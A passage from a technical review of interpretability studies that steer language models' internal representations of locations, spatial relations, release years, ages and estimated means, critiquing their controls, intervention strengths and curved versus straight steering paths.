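d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) )

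Here φ is latitude, λ is longitude and r is the Earth's radius. This measure treats 180° east and 180° west as the same line, whereas the usual squared error treats them as 360 degrees apart.

They edited a city's hidden state by following the probe's gradient, in steps that moved the decoded location either closer to the city's true location or farther from it.

They first measured the output of a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from the last layer's hidden states. The classifier's accuracy rose steadily as they moved GPT-Neo's intermediate states towards the true locations and fell as they moved them the other way. Random noise, a useful control, left accuracy unchanged. However, they supplied the true coordinates, so when the model had misplaced a city, the correct location came from the experimenters. The result shows that later layers carry the change forward in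 a form that affects country classification. It is weaker evidence that GPT-Neo ordinarily works out countries from coordinates, especially since the classifier isn't part of the model.

They then moved Tokyo's state until the location decoded from it was nearer to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but too little to change the predicted country.

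This shift is weaker evidence of a map than it looks, because a model that stores only countries would produce much the same pattern. The probe's weights would then be a sum of country directions, each multiplied by that country's coordinates. Moving an internal state along those weights towards the south and west would therefore strengthen the features of southern and western countries and weaken those of northern and eastern ones. This would favour South America over Asia, even though all the geography came from the probe.

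### Why accuracy fell so much more than it rose

The second output was GPT-Neo's own prediction of the next word after "[city] is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the representation of the city name's last token at layer 12, with 80 steps in each direction.

| | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +0.0018 | −0.4959 |
| Change in top-five accuracy | +0.0035 | −0.6984 |
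| Average change in the correct country's logit | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers moved the states away. The improvement from extra spatial information was tiny but held up over 100 repetitions. The researchers suggest that extra information could add little because the model was already close to its best performance, while removing it did great harm.

The two columns may also reflect interventions of very different sizes. With a linear probe, squared error and a step size of η, each step towards the target multiplies the remaining error by 1 − k, where k = 2η‖w‖², and each step away multiplies it by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, 80 steps towards the target shrink the error to about 0.0002 of its original size, while 80 steps away increase it about 2,000-fold. A city that the probe originally placed 5 degrees from its true latitude would end up more than 10,000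 degrees away, an impossible latitude. The state would also have moved about 2,000 times as far as in the other condition. A probe trained on distance over the Earth's surface would limit this growth, because that distance can't exceed half the circumference. But in either case, steps towards the target have no further effect once the error is gone, whereas steps away have no comparable stopping point.

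Accuracy should therefore drop sharply whether the model uses coordinates or the edit simply damages the state. Chen and colleagues report no random-noise control for this test, and they recorded only whether the model still named the correct country. Its wrong answers would be more informative, since countries near the decoded location would support the use of coordinates, whereas unrelated words would suggest damage. Shifts of equal length towards other real cities would also make the comparison fairer.

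### Can a country name respond gradually?

The most likely country can only change in steps, but an experimenter could calculate an expected location by averaging the countries' coordinates, weighted by their probabilities. That average could change smoothly even if probability gradually shifted only between Japan and Argentina, and no country located between them became more likely.

The order of the answers as the dose increases would be more informative. A straight line from Tokyo's latitude and longitude to those of Buenos Aires crosses China, India, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo before it reaches the Atlantic. If later layers convert coordinates into countries, some of these countries should become the most likely answer at intermediate doses. If the model stores only separate country features, each country's score should change at a roughly constant rate, and the answer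 should jump from Japan to somewhere in the Americas.

### Objects in described scenes

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions given in the prompt, such as "The cup is above the table," rather than stored facts. They found directions for six spatial relations in Llama-3.2-3B, reduced them to three dimensions with principal component analysis, and added them at the final token just before the model answered. They asked the model where the object was and counted a success if the answer contained the intended word. In 100 trials per relation, steering succeeded every time for above, below and left, 79 times for right, 62 times for in front and 5 times for behind, an overall rate of 74.3%.

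They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens. That can't explain why "behind", a single word, did so much worse. The reduction to three dimensions may have discarded most of what distinguished "behind". In the original space at layer 24, the directions for "in front" and "behind" were nearly perpendicular, and they became almost exact opposites only after the reduction. The steering may also have been too weak for this one word.

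The table gives each success rate for only one size of shift, so it can't show whether a low rate means that the shift was too small or that its direction was wrong. If a larger shift raised the rate for "behind" from 5% to 90%, the original shift was too small, but if the rate stayed at 5% at every size, the direction would be wrong. A rate of 100% is just as hard to interpret, because the shift could have been barely large enough to change the answer or ten times larger than necessary. The rate also doesn't show how far left the cup moved.

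A vector added at the final token before the answer may only make the word "left" more likely, without changing the cup's represented position in a way that affects other answers. A response curve wouldn't solve this problem by itself, but asking a second question would help. If the edit has moved the cup to the left of the table, the model should also answer that the table is to the right of the cup.

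Tehenan and colleagues don't report a random-direction control, and related work suggests that it would have mattered. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited models' internal representations of where objects were in photographs. Across 11 models that handle both images and text, these edits reversed a median of 64.6% of answers, but noise vectors of the same length reversed 29.5%. Successfully steering a model towards "left" also shows little if the model usually gives that answer anyway. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, found that some text-only models scored 50% on questions about relative position by nearly always answering "left" or "above".

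Song and colleagues also made edits much earlier in the prompt, copying the hidden states of two objects' names from one description into another in which the objects had swapped places. Averaged over all layers, this reversed 20.0% of answers in Mistral 7B, 15.6% in Qwen3-8B and 10.3% in Mistral-Nemo. These averages include late layers, where the edit comes too late because information about the positions has already reached the question's tokens. The edit also shifted the hidden states at the objects' later mention in the question along the relevant spatial axis. Despite their lower success rates, these edits are better evidence that the models track positions than edits at the final token.

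### A response curve for left and right

Kang and colleagues came closer to measuring a response curve. They pasted objects into each cell of a four-by-four grid on a background image and recorded the hidden state of the object's name in the question. For each cell, they subtracted the average over all 16 cells, then averaged the result over objects to get a location code. They then took an object in a real photograph, added one cell's code to the hidden state of the object's name, and subtracted the code of the mirror-image cell. Codes from the right of the grid made "right" more likely, and codes from the left did the same for "left". Moving the code across the grid also changed the probabilities of "near" and "far".

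The design makes it hard to judge whether the response was proportional. Every code was scaled to five times the hidden state's length, so codes for the outer and inner columns differ less than they should. On an ideal grid, the outer columns are three times as far from the centre line as the inner ones. After the rescaling, the sideways push for the outer columns, averaged over the rows, is only about 1.6 times that for the inner ones. Such a large multiple also seems to take the state well outside its natural range.

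The effect appears to depend on which vector is added and to which word, at least in similar models. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports almost no effect from adding a vector for the wrong axis to the object's name, or from adding the correct vector to an unrelated word.

### Outputs measured in degrees and miles

An answer in degrees or kilometres would avoid many of these problems. Heinzerling and Inui's edits to latitude and longitude had such an output, and a newer example comes from a transformer that produces routes instead of text. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a model trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan, which predicts one move at a time, such as north or southwest. They sorted its hidden states into 16 groups by the direction of the destination, averaged each group to get μ_b, and combined the averages into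 two axes:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b,  v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

Here θ_b is the bearing at the middle of group b. The angle of a hidden state in the plane of these axes gives the bearing of the destination. To steer the taxi, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the state's component in this plane with one pointing in a direction they chose. They did this at every move, for up to 12 moves, then measured the direction from the taxi's starting point to its end point.

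Over 16 target bearings, the median error was 18.1 degrees. A taxi that ignored the edit would be off by about 90 degrees on average, and the best possible routes through the streets had a median error of 1.0 degrees. So the output follows the target value around the whole circle with moderate accuracy. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the taxi's heading and the target for different lengths of the added vector. Lengths are given as multiples of the length of the rest of the hidden state.

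| Strength | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.834 | 0.892 | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.512 |

Steering improved up to a strength of 1 but was much worse at 2. Testing only at 2 would have made the compass look like a poor explanation of how the model navigates.

The same study gives a good reason to take the country-membership explanation seriously. A linear regression recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections with an R² of 0.988. On a randomly initialised copy of the network, R² was still 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. Beckmann and colleagues show that the trained model uses a separate direction for each intersection, but not that it uses these coordinates. When they replaced the current intersection's direction with that of another, the model chose the correct next move for the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared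 with 8.0% for randomly chosen intersections. Coordinates can therefore be recovered almost perfectly from a model that relies, at least in part, on separate directions for individual places.

Tests of distance have been less direct. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026), De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts in which a British town is "located two hundred miles from the city of", using 20 distances from five to a thousand miles. They replaced part of the model's computation with the corresponding part from a prompt that used the word "near". The effect was generally larger for longer distances, though weaker for "a hundred" and "a thousand" miles. They measured it as a change in next-word probabilities, but could have used the same data to measure it in miles by looking up how far the predicted cities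 are from the town.

A model does not necessarily use the same coordinates to answer every spatial question. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 numbered cities without giving them the coordinates. Linear probes recovered the coordinates from most of the models. Park then took a model that had learned all seven types of question and taught it 100 invented cities using only distance questions. The model could answer further distance questions about the new cities, but not the other types of question. When the new cities were taught through angle questions instead, the learning did carry over to other tasks. If all the tasks used the same coordinates, learning a city's location from distances should have helped with the other tasks too, unless training stored the new information elsewhere.

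Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the distances and bearings between 1,024 landmarks on an imaginary map 100 kilometres wide. The trained model predicted distances between new pairs with an average error of 0.11%, and a nonlinear probe located landmarks to within 1.2 kilometres on average, compared with 39 before training. Their evidence for an internal map comes from probes, but an intervention could test it directly. Moving a landmark's hidden state 10 kilometres east should reduce its stated distance to a landmark 60 kilometres due east to 50 kilometres, and increase its distance to one 40 kilometres due north to only 41.2. An edit that just made all distances larger or smaller could not produce both changes.

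## Release years of songs, films and books

Release years suit these experiments because an experimenter can measure exactly how far an answer is from the expected year. Two studies have shifted the release years that a model gives, and both used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 32-layer model from 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of a single neuron that tracks release dates. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, moved the hidden state towards a chosen year, using a curve fitted to about 14,750 works.

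| | Gurnee and Tegmark | Modell |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | One neuron's activation | Hidden state, using a curve in three dimensions |
| Place | Layer 19, every token | One layer at a time, last token of the title |
| Dose | Pinned value | Target year |
| Output | Probability of the digit after "19" | Probability of each year from 1945 to 2025 |
| Works | 3 | 1,400 |
| Comparison | Nine other neurons | The unedited model |

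### One neuron and three works

Gurnee and Tegmark found the neuron by looking for weights that point in nearly the same direction as their probe. They then gave the model prompts about a famous song, a film and a book, each ending in "was written in 19". The next token is a single digit for the decade, so a 7 means the 1970s. They held the neuron at a range of values and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. For all three works, changing the neuron's value was enough to change the predicted decade.

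This shows that one of the 11,008 neurons in the layer can alter an answer about a date, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. A neuron that could do this for only 37% of works would still succeed on three random ones about 5% of the time, and these three were famous examples rather than a random sample. Gurnee and Tegmark give no slope or rank correlation, so the experiment gives no estimate of how many years a given change in activation shifts the answer. The prompt fixes the century, so no value of the neuron could move a book to 2005, and the measurement doesn't include the last digit of the year.

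The controls were the first nine neurons in the same layer. Even if the time neuron were no different from them, it would have a one in ten chance of showing the largest effect. Pinning different neurons at the same value also shifts the hidden state by different amounts. A fairer comparison would match the sizes of the shifts and use many more control neurons.

Another difficulty is that the neuron was pinned on every token, including the "19" from which the model predicts the decade. Pinning it there may simply raise the score of "8" relative to "6", without changing anything the model has stored about the work. Modell's results make this more likely, since edits to the title's last token had lost most of their effect by about layer 19. Pinning the neuron only on the title, and then only on the final token, would show which of the two matters.

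Gurnee and Tegmark also set this neuron to zero in the Wikipedia test they ran on the location neurons. Of the ten tokens whose predictions worsened most, seven were parts of titles, such as the first word of an album's name, and only two were digits in years. The probability of the worse affected digit, the 7 in a range beginning "1958–19", fell to about 40% of its previous value. The neuron evidently contributes to other predictions about entertainment as well as to dates. Gurnee and Tegmark expect models to spread most features over many neurons, which would make a single neuron the wrong unit to study.

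### Fitting a curve through the years

Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, assumes that a hidden state is a sum of two parts:

x = φ(z) + η

Here z is the release year, φ(z) is the part of the state that depends on z, and η is the rest of the state. If φ(z) moves along a straight line as z goes from 1950 to 2020, a single direction describes it. If the path bends, it spans two or more dimensions, and the probe has to recover its shape.

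An ordinary linear probe predicts the year itself. The first step of the Manifold Probe is to find which functions of the year a linear readout can predict best. It chooses a function f together with weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)²

plus penalties on large weights and on sharp bends in f. The function must average zero and have a variance of one, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly and mean nothing. Once the best function is found, the procedure looks for the next best among those uncorrelated with it, and so on.

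The functions of the year that a linear readout can recover show the shape of the path. If the path is a straight line, the readout can recover the year but not, for example, how close the year is to the middle of the period. Suppose instead that the path is an arch, with 1950 and 2020 at its feet and 1985 at the top. Height is a linear function of position, so a linear readout can separate the middle years from both the early and the late ones. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, that the geometry of such a representation fully determines which functions are linearly readable.

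The second step finds the direction that carries each function, by regressing the hidden states on the function's values. The solution is an average over the n training works:

u_k = (1/n) Σ f_k(z_i) (x_i − x̄)

Apart from its scale, this is the formula for the first PLS direction, which Heinzerling and Inui used for birth years, with f_k(z) in place of the year. The last step adds the pieces together:

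φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z)

Modell kept three functions for the steering experiment and fitted a separate curve at each layer. The most readable function was very close to the year itself at every layer, so the curve's first term is nearly a straight line along the first PLS direction. The other two terms make the curve bend.

Modell also rotated the top five functions at layer 16 so that each was close to zero for most years. The rotated functions roughly separate the decades, which would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that models store reference points at several scales and represent each date as a combination of the nearest ones. However, a linear readout recovered the rotated functions with an R² of only 0.34 to 0.44, compared with about 0.79 for the year itself in Gurnee and Tegmark's probe of the same model. The number of functions may also have influenced their width,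 because five smooth functions that divide 70 years between them will tend to cover about 14 years each, whether or not the model has any special representation of decades.

The method also assumes that a work's year is independent of its other properties. This doesn't quite hold for these data because, as Gurnee and Tegmark note, songs, films and books are unevenly distributed over the period. If films were more common among the older works, the early end of the curve would partly reflect the difference between films and songs. Moving a song's representation towards 1955 might then also make it more like a film's.

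### Steering 1,400 works to 70 target years

To steer a work towards a target year z*, Modell changed the hidden state of the last token of its title:

x' = x + 100 φ(z*)

The experiment used 200 works from each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, none of which were used to fit the curves. With 32 layers and 70 target years, each work needed 2,240 edited runs, for a total of more than 3.1 million. Modell recorded the probability of every year from 1945 to 2025 and measured success as the total probability of the years within two years of the target. An unedited model that always gave the same year, such as 1974, would be within two years of five of the 70 targets, so the baseline score is about 7%.

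Success peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade of release. It fell sharply after layer 15, and from layer 20 onwards it was no better than in the unedited model, presumably because the model had already copied the date from the title's tokens to later ones. The probe's accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so in the later layers the probe could still read a year from a state that no longer affected the answer. Both success and the best layer for the edit also varied a good deal with the target year.

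Modell presents the success rates only as plots. For layers 3 to 20, a grid shows the average probability of each answer for each target. Dark streaks run along its diagonal, which means that aiming for 1974 tends to make answers around 1974 more likely. But the colour scale stops at 0.1, so a cell at 10% looks the same as one at 90%, and the streaks can make success look higher than it is. Success would be 50% if each of the five years around the target had a probability of exactly 0.1, but only 10%, hardly above the baseline, if the target year had that probability and its neighbours had none.

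An average of 0.1 could also come from different patterns of response. After the edit, the model might assign the target year a probability of 10% for every work, or 100% for one work in ten and 0% for the rest. The standard deviation across works would be zero in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so Modell's separate plot of standard deviations helps distinguish such cases.

A model that represents only decades could also score fairly well on the success measure. If an edit always produced the right decade but a random last digit, the success rate would be 50% for a target of 1975 and 30% for 1970, because 1968 and 1969 belong to the previous decade. The average over all ten last digits would be 44%. On the grid, however, such a model would produce square blocks along the diagonal rather than streaks. The streaks are therefore better evidence than any success rate below 44% that edits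 can control the year more finely than by decade.

The edits barely changed the probability that the model gave a year at all, except when the target was in the 1950s. Success rates for those targets are harder to interpret, because a low rate can mean that the model gave the wrong year or that it gave none. Dividing the success rate by the probability of giving any year would separate the two.

The disruption may occur because the size of the push differs between targets. The vector φ(z*) is the typical difference between works from the target year and the average work, so it is longer for years whose works differ more from the average. If the dataset contains more recent works than old ones, the 1950s would be furthest from the average and get the longest vectors.

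The multiplier of 100 makes such differences more important. As Modell defines the curve, a multiplier of 1 adds the whole typical difference for a year. The edit adds 100 times that, the only strength Modell reports. The formula also leaves in the part of the state that encodes the original year, although that part hardly matters at this strength. Such a large push probably takes the state well outside its natural range along the curve. In the earlier taxi experiment, doubling the best strength made steering much worse, so it is rather surprising that the model still answers with a year for most targets here. Repeating the experiment with multipliers from 1 to 100 would show whether the diagonal appears at realistic strengths.

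Modell describes the result as influencing the model's "internal belief" about release dates. The location of the edit gives this some support, because the change has to carry over from the title to the answer and so can't work only by raising a digit's score at the output. But the model answered only one kind of question. If the edit changed the model's belief about an album's release year from 1994 to 1974, the model should also place the album before one from 1980, and perhaps stop describing it as a CD release.

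### What a target year adds to a longer step

When Heinzerling and Inui shifted a model's representation of Karl Popper's birth year by increasing amounts along one direction, they could predict only the order of the answers. Choosing a target year allows a more exact prediction. An edit aimed at 1974 fails if the model answers 1964 or 1984, even if the answer has moved the right way. The experiment repeats this test for 70 targets.

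Targets in the middle of the range are especially informative, because a longer and longer step along one direction may pass them by. Take an invented model that gives a film a probability of 0.80 of being from the 1960s, 0.15 from the 1980s and 0.05 from the 2000s. Suppose that a step of length s lowers the logit for the 1960s by s, leaves the 1980s alone and raises the 2000s by s. The probability of the 1980s is then

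0.15 / (0.80e^(−s) + 0.15 + 0.05e^s)

The middle decade's probability never exceeds 27%. At that point the other two decades have 36% each, and any longer step favours the 2000s. A second direction that raised the middle decade relative to both ends would remove the limit. In a real model, the nonlinear layers after the edit might remove the limit without a second direction, so experimenters have to test whether one is necessary.

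Modell's experiment can't settle this because it includes no comparison with a straight direction. It also doesn't include random vectors, but the 70 targets partly make up for that, since a push that merely disrupted the model would not favour 1974 with one vector and 1994 with another. Nothing in the design makes up for the missing comparison with a straight direction. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) similarly argues that steering along a fitted curve, in this and related studies, shows that the model uses what the curve captures but doesn't compare the curve with other shapes.

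Dropping only the second and third functions would give an unfairly weak baseline for the straight direction. If the works were spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, the first function would be close to zero in 1985, the average year. An edit aimed at 1985 would then add almost nothing, and a film from 1955 would stay in 1955. A fairer baseline would calculate, for each work, the step along a straight direction that brings a linear probe's reading to the target year. The comparison would use the same works, layers and measure of success for both methods, and test each over a range of strengths.

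If the straight edits reached the middle years as often as the curve did, steering would not need the bends, however clearly the probe detects them. It is hard to predict from the probe's results alone whether they would. The probe reads the year itself better than any other function, which favours a straight direction. But *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.2 estimates the parameters of a normal distribution, a different task, standard linear steering takes hidden states off the curved surface where they normally lie.

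## Ages and estimated averages on straight and curved paths

Modell moved release years along a fitted curve but did not try a straight path to the same targets. Two other studies from 2026 compare straight and curved paths. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) covers a model that adds ages, and *The Shape of Beliefs* covers one that estimates the mean of a list of numbers. In both, the output passed through the intermediate values more faithfully on the curved path than on the straight one. It is less clear how much this reveals about how the models handle these quantities, because both studies edit the representations very late in the computation.

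### A curve through 91 ages

Each prompt in the ages task gives Alice's age, states how many years older Bob is, and ends with "Bob is". If Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older, the model should continue with 12. Alice's age runs from 1 to 99 and the age gap from 1 to 10. Wurgaft and colleagues kept the 909 combinations with answers from 10 to 100, about ten for each of the 91 possible answers. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, writes each of these ages as a single token, so one prediction gives the probability of every age. Llama 2, by comparison, writes numbers one digit at a time.

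They saved the hidden state of the last token at layer 28 of 32 and used principal component analysis to reduce its 4,096 numbers to 64. They then averaged the states of all prompts with the same correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the 91 averages in order of age. Each point on this curve corresponds to an age, so the dose is a target age. They fitted a second curve to the model's average output probabilities for each answer. This curve describes the model's normal outputs as the answer rises from 10 to 100.

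### Fifty steps from one age to another

For the intervention, they randomly chose up to 50 pairs of ages and placed 50 points along both a straight and a curved path between each pair's average states. The points are equally far apart on the straight path and separated by equal differences in age on the curved one. Between 36 and 91, for example, neighboring points on the curve are about 1.1 years apart. They replaced the last token's state at layer 28 with each point in turn, ran the remaining layers, and averaged the output probabilities over 16 prompts.

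Probability moved steadily from each age to the next along the curve, but on the straight path it jumped between distant ages, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to the task had a higher combined probability than any single answer. Averaging over prompts could have smoothed out jumps, as with Heinzerling and Inui's averages, but it could not have put the ages in order.

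A straight path can skip the ages in between for the same reason that a longer step could skip the middle decade in the invented film example. If only a linear map and the softmax follow the edit, each age's logit at the halfway point is the average of its logits at the two ends. An age such as 50 can therefore stay unlikely all the way from 30 to 70, whereas a curved path can pass through the average state for 50.

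### How far the outputs depart from normal

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unusual the outputs were by comparing each one with the curve of normal outputs. For an output that gives age i a probability of p_i, and a normal output that gives it q_i, the distance is

D = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

The sum includes one extra category for all tokens that aren't ages. D is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they overlap less. At each of the 50 points on a path, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs, then added up these distances. The total averaged 5.21 for the curved path and 13.49 for the straight one.

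These totals average 0.104 and 0.270 per point. If the normal output gave one age a probability of 100%, a steered output that gave that age about 81% would score 0.104, and one that gave it about 58% would score 0.270. So even the curved path produced outputs that differed noticeably from normal ones.

The measure doesn't depend on the order of the outputs along a path. A path whose output stayed at 36 for 25 points and then switched to 91 for the other 25 could score zero, because each output would be normal on its own. A low score therefore doesn't show that the answer passed through the ages in between.

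The two paths also differed in how much of each prompt's state was replaced. Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 principal components on the curved path but overwrote the whole state on the straight path. The larger departure on the straight path could come from this additional replacement as well as from the path's shape.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, removed this difference by confining both paths to 64 components. They used the same task with an instruction-tuned version of the model, again at layer 28. They also tested their own path, which replaces the whole state. To build it, they trained a small network to arrange hidden states by how much the resulting outputs differ.

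| | Straight path | Curved path | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the state replaced | 64 components | 64 components | Whole state |
| Departure from normal outputs | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |
| Probability of the target age at the end | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.785 |
| Points where an age was the most likely token | 41% | 48% | 100% |
| Share of the ages in between that the path visited | – | 95% | 14% |
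| Length of the output's path | 0.543 | 8.135 | 1.095 |

The departure scores are on a different scale from the earlier ones, so only the relative performance of the two paths can be compared with the earlier results. The curve, which previously had the advantage, now does slightly worse than the line. The earlier gap between 5.21 and 13.49 did not replicate under this fairer comparison, although the prompts and the model version also changed.

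The orderly progression through the ages did replicate. The curved path visited 95% of the ages between its ends. This is close to the maximum for randomly chosen pairs of ages, because some pairs are more than 50 years apart and each path has only 50 points. An age was the most likely next token at fewer than half of the points, so the count of visited ages is presumably based on the most likely age at each point, even where another token was more likely.

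The last row of the table sums the distances between outputs at successive points, where 0 means identical outputs and 1 means outputs with no overlap. Oozeer and colleagues interpret the curve's length of 8.135 as a sign that it overshoots, but a path that visits every age should be about that long. Moving a probability of 0.138 from one age to the next, with the other probabilities unchanged, adds √0.138, or 0.37, to the length. Two randomly chosen ages are about 31 years apart on average, so passing through every age between them would add about 11, or less if the outputs for neighbouring ages overlap.

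The straight path's low departure score is weak evidence in its favor, because its output hardly changed. The learned path reached the target decisively but skipped most of the ages on the way, so success at the end of a path is a poor guide to how the output changes along it. The experiment did not compare a straight path with a fitted curve when both replace the whole state. Oozeer and colleagues list this comparison among their next steps.

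### Comparing distances, and searching in reverse

For every pair of ages, Wurgaft and colleagues also measured the distance along the curve of hidden states and the distance along the curve of normal outputs. These two distances had a correlation of 0.999. The straight-line distance between hidden states had a correlation of only 0.36 with the distance along the output curve. All of these distances come from unedited runs and the curves fitted to them, so they don't measure how far a given edit moves the answer.

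The correlation of 0.999 is also less remarkable than it seems. Both curves pass through the same ages in the same order, so ages further apart have more steps between them on both. Even if the lengths of the steps between neighbouring ages varied at random by about 30% on each curve, independently of the other, the correlation would still be about 0.99.

The low correlation for straight lines is more informative, because it means that the straight-line distance between two hidden states poorly predicts the number of ages between their answers. An experimenter therefore can't convert a step length into years at a fixed rate. But this correlation is between a straight distance and a curved one. Straight-line distances between outputs would also level off as the age gap grows, since the outputs for 20 and 40 may overlap no more than those for 20 and 80. They might match the straight-line distances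 between hidden states much better.

The reverse test starts from the outputs. The researchers took evenly spaced points on the curve of normal outputs between two ages and searched for a path of hidden states that would produce them. The search began with a straight line and adjusted ten control points to bring the outputs closer to their targets. They then calculated how well the resulting path agreed with the curve fitted to the hidden states:

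R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the path to the curve) / (sum of squared distances from the path to its own mean)

For ages, R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The search moved towards the fitted curve without using it, and could have ended at any other states that gave the right outputs, so the reverse test is better evidence for the curve than the distance correlation. But the agreement is partial, and weaker than for letters, weekdays and months, where R² was between 0.75 and 0.78. Ten control points may have been too few for ages, because the curve from 36 to 91 passes through 56 averages and a path with so few control points can't follow every bend.

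### Editing an answer that the model has already computed

Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer to ensure the model had finished computing the relevant information. By layer 28, the last token's state mostly needs to encode which token the few remaining layers should produce, so changing it from 36 to 37 is close to changing the answer directly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the model represents Alice's age while it is computing Bob's. The close match between the two curves is also less surprising at this layer, since little computation separates the hidden states from the outputs.

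The orderly response is also partly due to how Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the curve. They averaged the model's states over prompts with the same answer, such as 7 plus 5 and 3 plus 9, which largely cancels out differences between the ages being added. They then arranged the averages by age. There is an average for every whole year, so every point on the curve is within half a year of one. If the average state for each age makes the model give that age, a path through the averages in order will almost automatically produce the ages in order. A curve through the same averages in a shuffled order would probably produce the ages in that shuffled order.

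A harder test would fit the curve only to every tenth age and check whether points along it make the model answer with the ages in between. If a curve fitted to the states for 30, 40 and 50 made the model answer 37 at the right point, that answer could not come from an average the experimenters had placed at that point.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested how much the choice of layer matters. They used the same model and the same kind of fitted curve, but for the days of the week. When they edited the answer position at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, the output changed smoothly. When they instead edited the token for the day named in the question at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and changed rapidly between days. On the arithmetic prompts, a small push along the curve at layer 2 changed the state at layer 28 about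 3.6 times as much between two days as it did at a day. At the answer position, edits before layer 18 did not produce the intended answers.

An intervention can therefore produce a stepped response when applied early in a model and a smooth one when applied near the output. Gupta and colleagues found that the steps became more pronounced as more layers separated the edit from the measurement. So the smooth response for ages at layer 28 is weak evidence that earlier layers use a continuous scale, and it doesn't show that they use separate categories either. Unlike days of the week, ages can take intermediate values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities to future work.

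They also tested whether a point halfway between two days represents a time of day. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day's state halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of equal length along a direction that separates early from late times made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. A random push of that length changed it by less than 0.03 hours. So a fitted curve can pass through points that don't represent intermediate values, even when it puts the known values in the correct order.

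### Moving an estimated mean from 300 towards 700

*The Shape of Beliefs* describes an experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, with a quantity that the model infers from examples. The prompt is a long list of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely match that distribution. Each number is a single token, so the researchers could calculate the mean and standard deviation of the prediction. If an edit is meant to change only the mean, any change in the standard deviation is a side effect.

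One experiment used last-layer states for lists of numbers with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The straight path started from states for a mean of 300 and added increasing multiples of the difference between the average states for 700 and 300. When the predicted mean reached 500, the prediction was much wider than at the start. Following a curve fitted through the average states kept the predicted standard deviation much closer to 100.

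The study plots the widening but doesn't give a number for it. For comparison, a model that gave equal weight to distributions around 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. A smooth rise in the mean, like an average location that drifts from Japan to Argentina, could result from either moving a single estimate or transferring weight from one distribution to the other.

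The widening is not an inevitable result of taking a straight path. Because the edit is in the last layer, only a rescaling and a linear map come before the softmax. Leaving the rescaling aside, the halfway state gives each number x the average of its logits at the two ends. For two ideal normal distributions with standard deviation σ, that average is

½ [−(x − 300)² / 2σ² − (x − 700)² / 2σ²] = −(x − 500)² / 2σ² + constant

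This describes a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation. If the model's logits followed the formula exactly, the straight path would work perfectly.

The failure may occur because the logits level off for numbers far from the mean. When the mean is 300 and σ is 100, the formula puts the logit of 700 at 8 below the peak. Suppose no logit in the model falls more than 4 below the peak. The halfway state would then give 300, 500 and 700 equal logits, and the prediction would be very wide. A plot of the logits at the two ends would show whether this happens.

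The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the different means apart and built steering directions from its weights. Steering in a straight line along the difference between the weights for 700 and 300 again widened the predicted distribution. A curved path that combined the weights for all the means kept the standard deviation roughly constant, but only while the predicted mean was between about 300 and 500.

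The model also makes wide predictions without any intervention. In another test, the researchers gave it 1,000 numbers from the distribution around 300, followed by numbers from the one around 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the prediction widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. This weakens the case that the straight path produces unnatural outputs, because a wide prediction centred near 500, though unusual for a list with a standard deviation of 100, is a reasonable response to a list whose mean has just changed. Comparing the hidden states on the straight path with those the model passes through after such a change would show whether the edit creates an abnormal state or one of normal uncertainty.

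## Numbers being added

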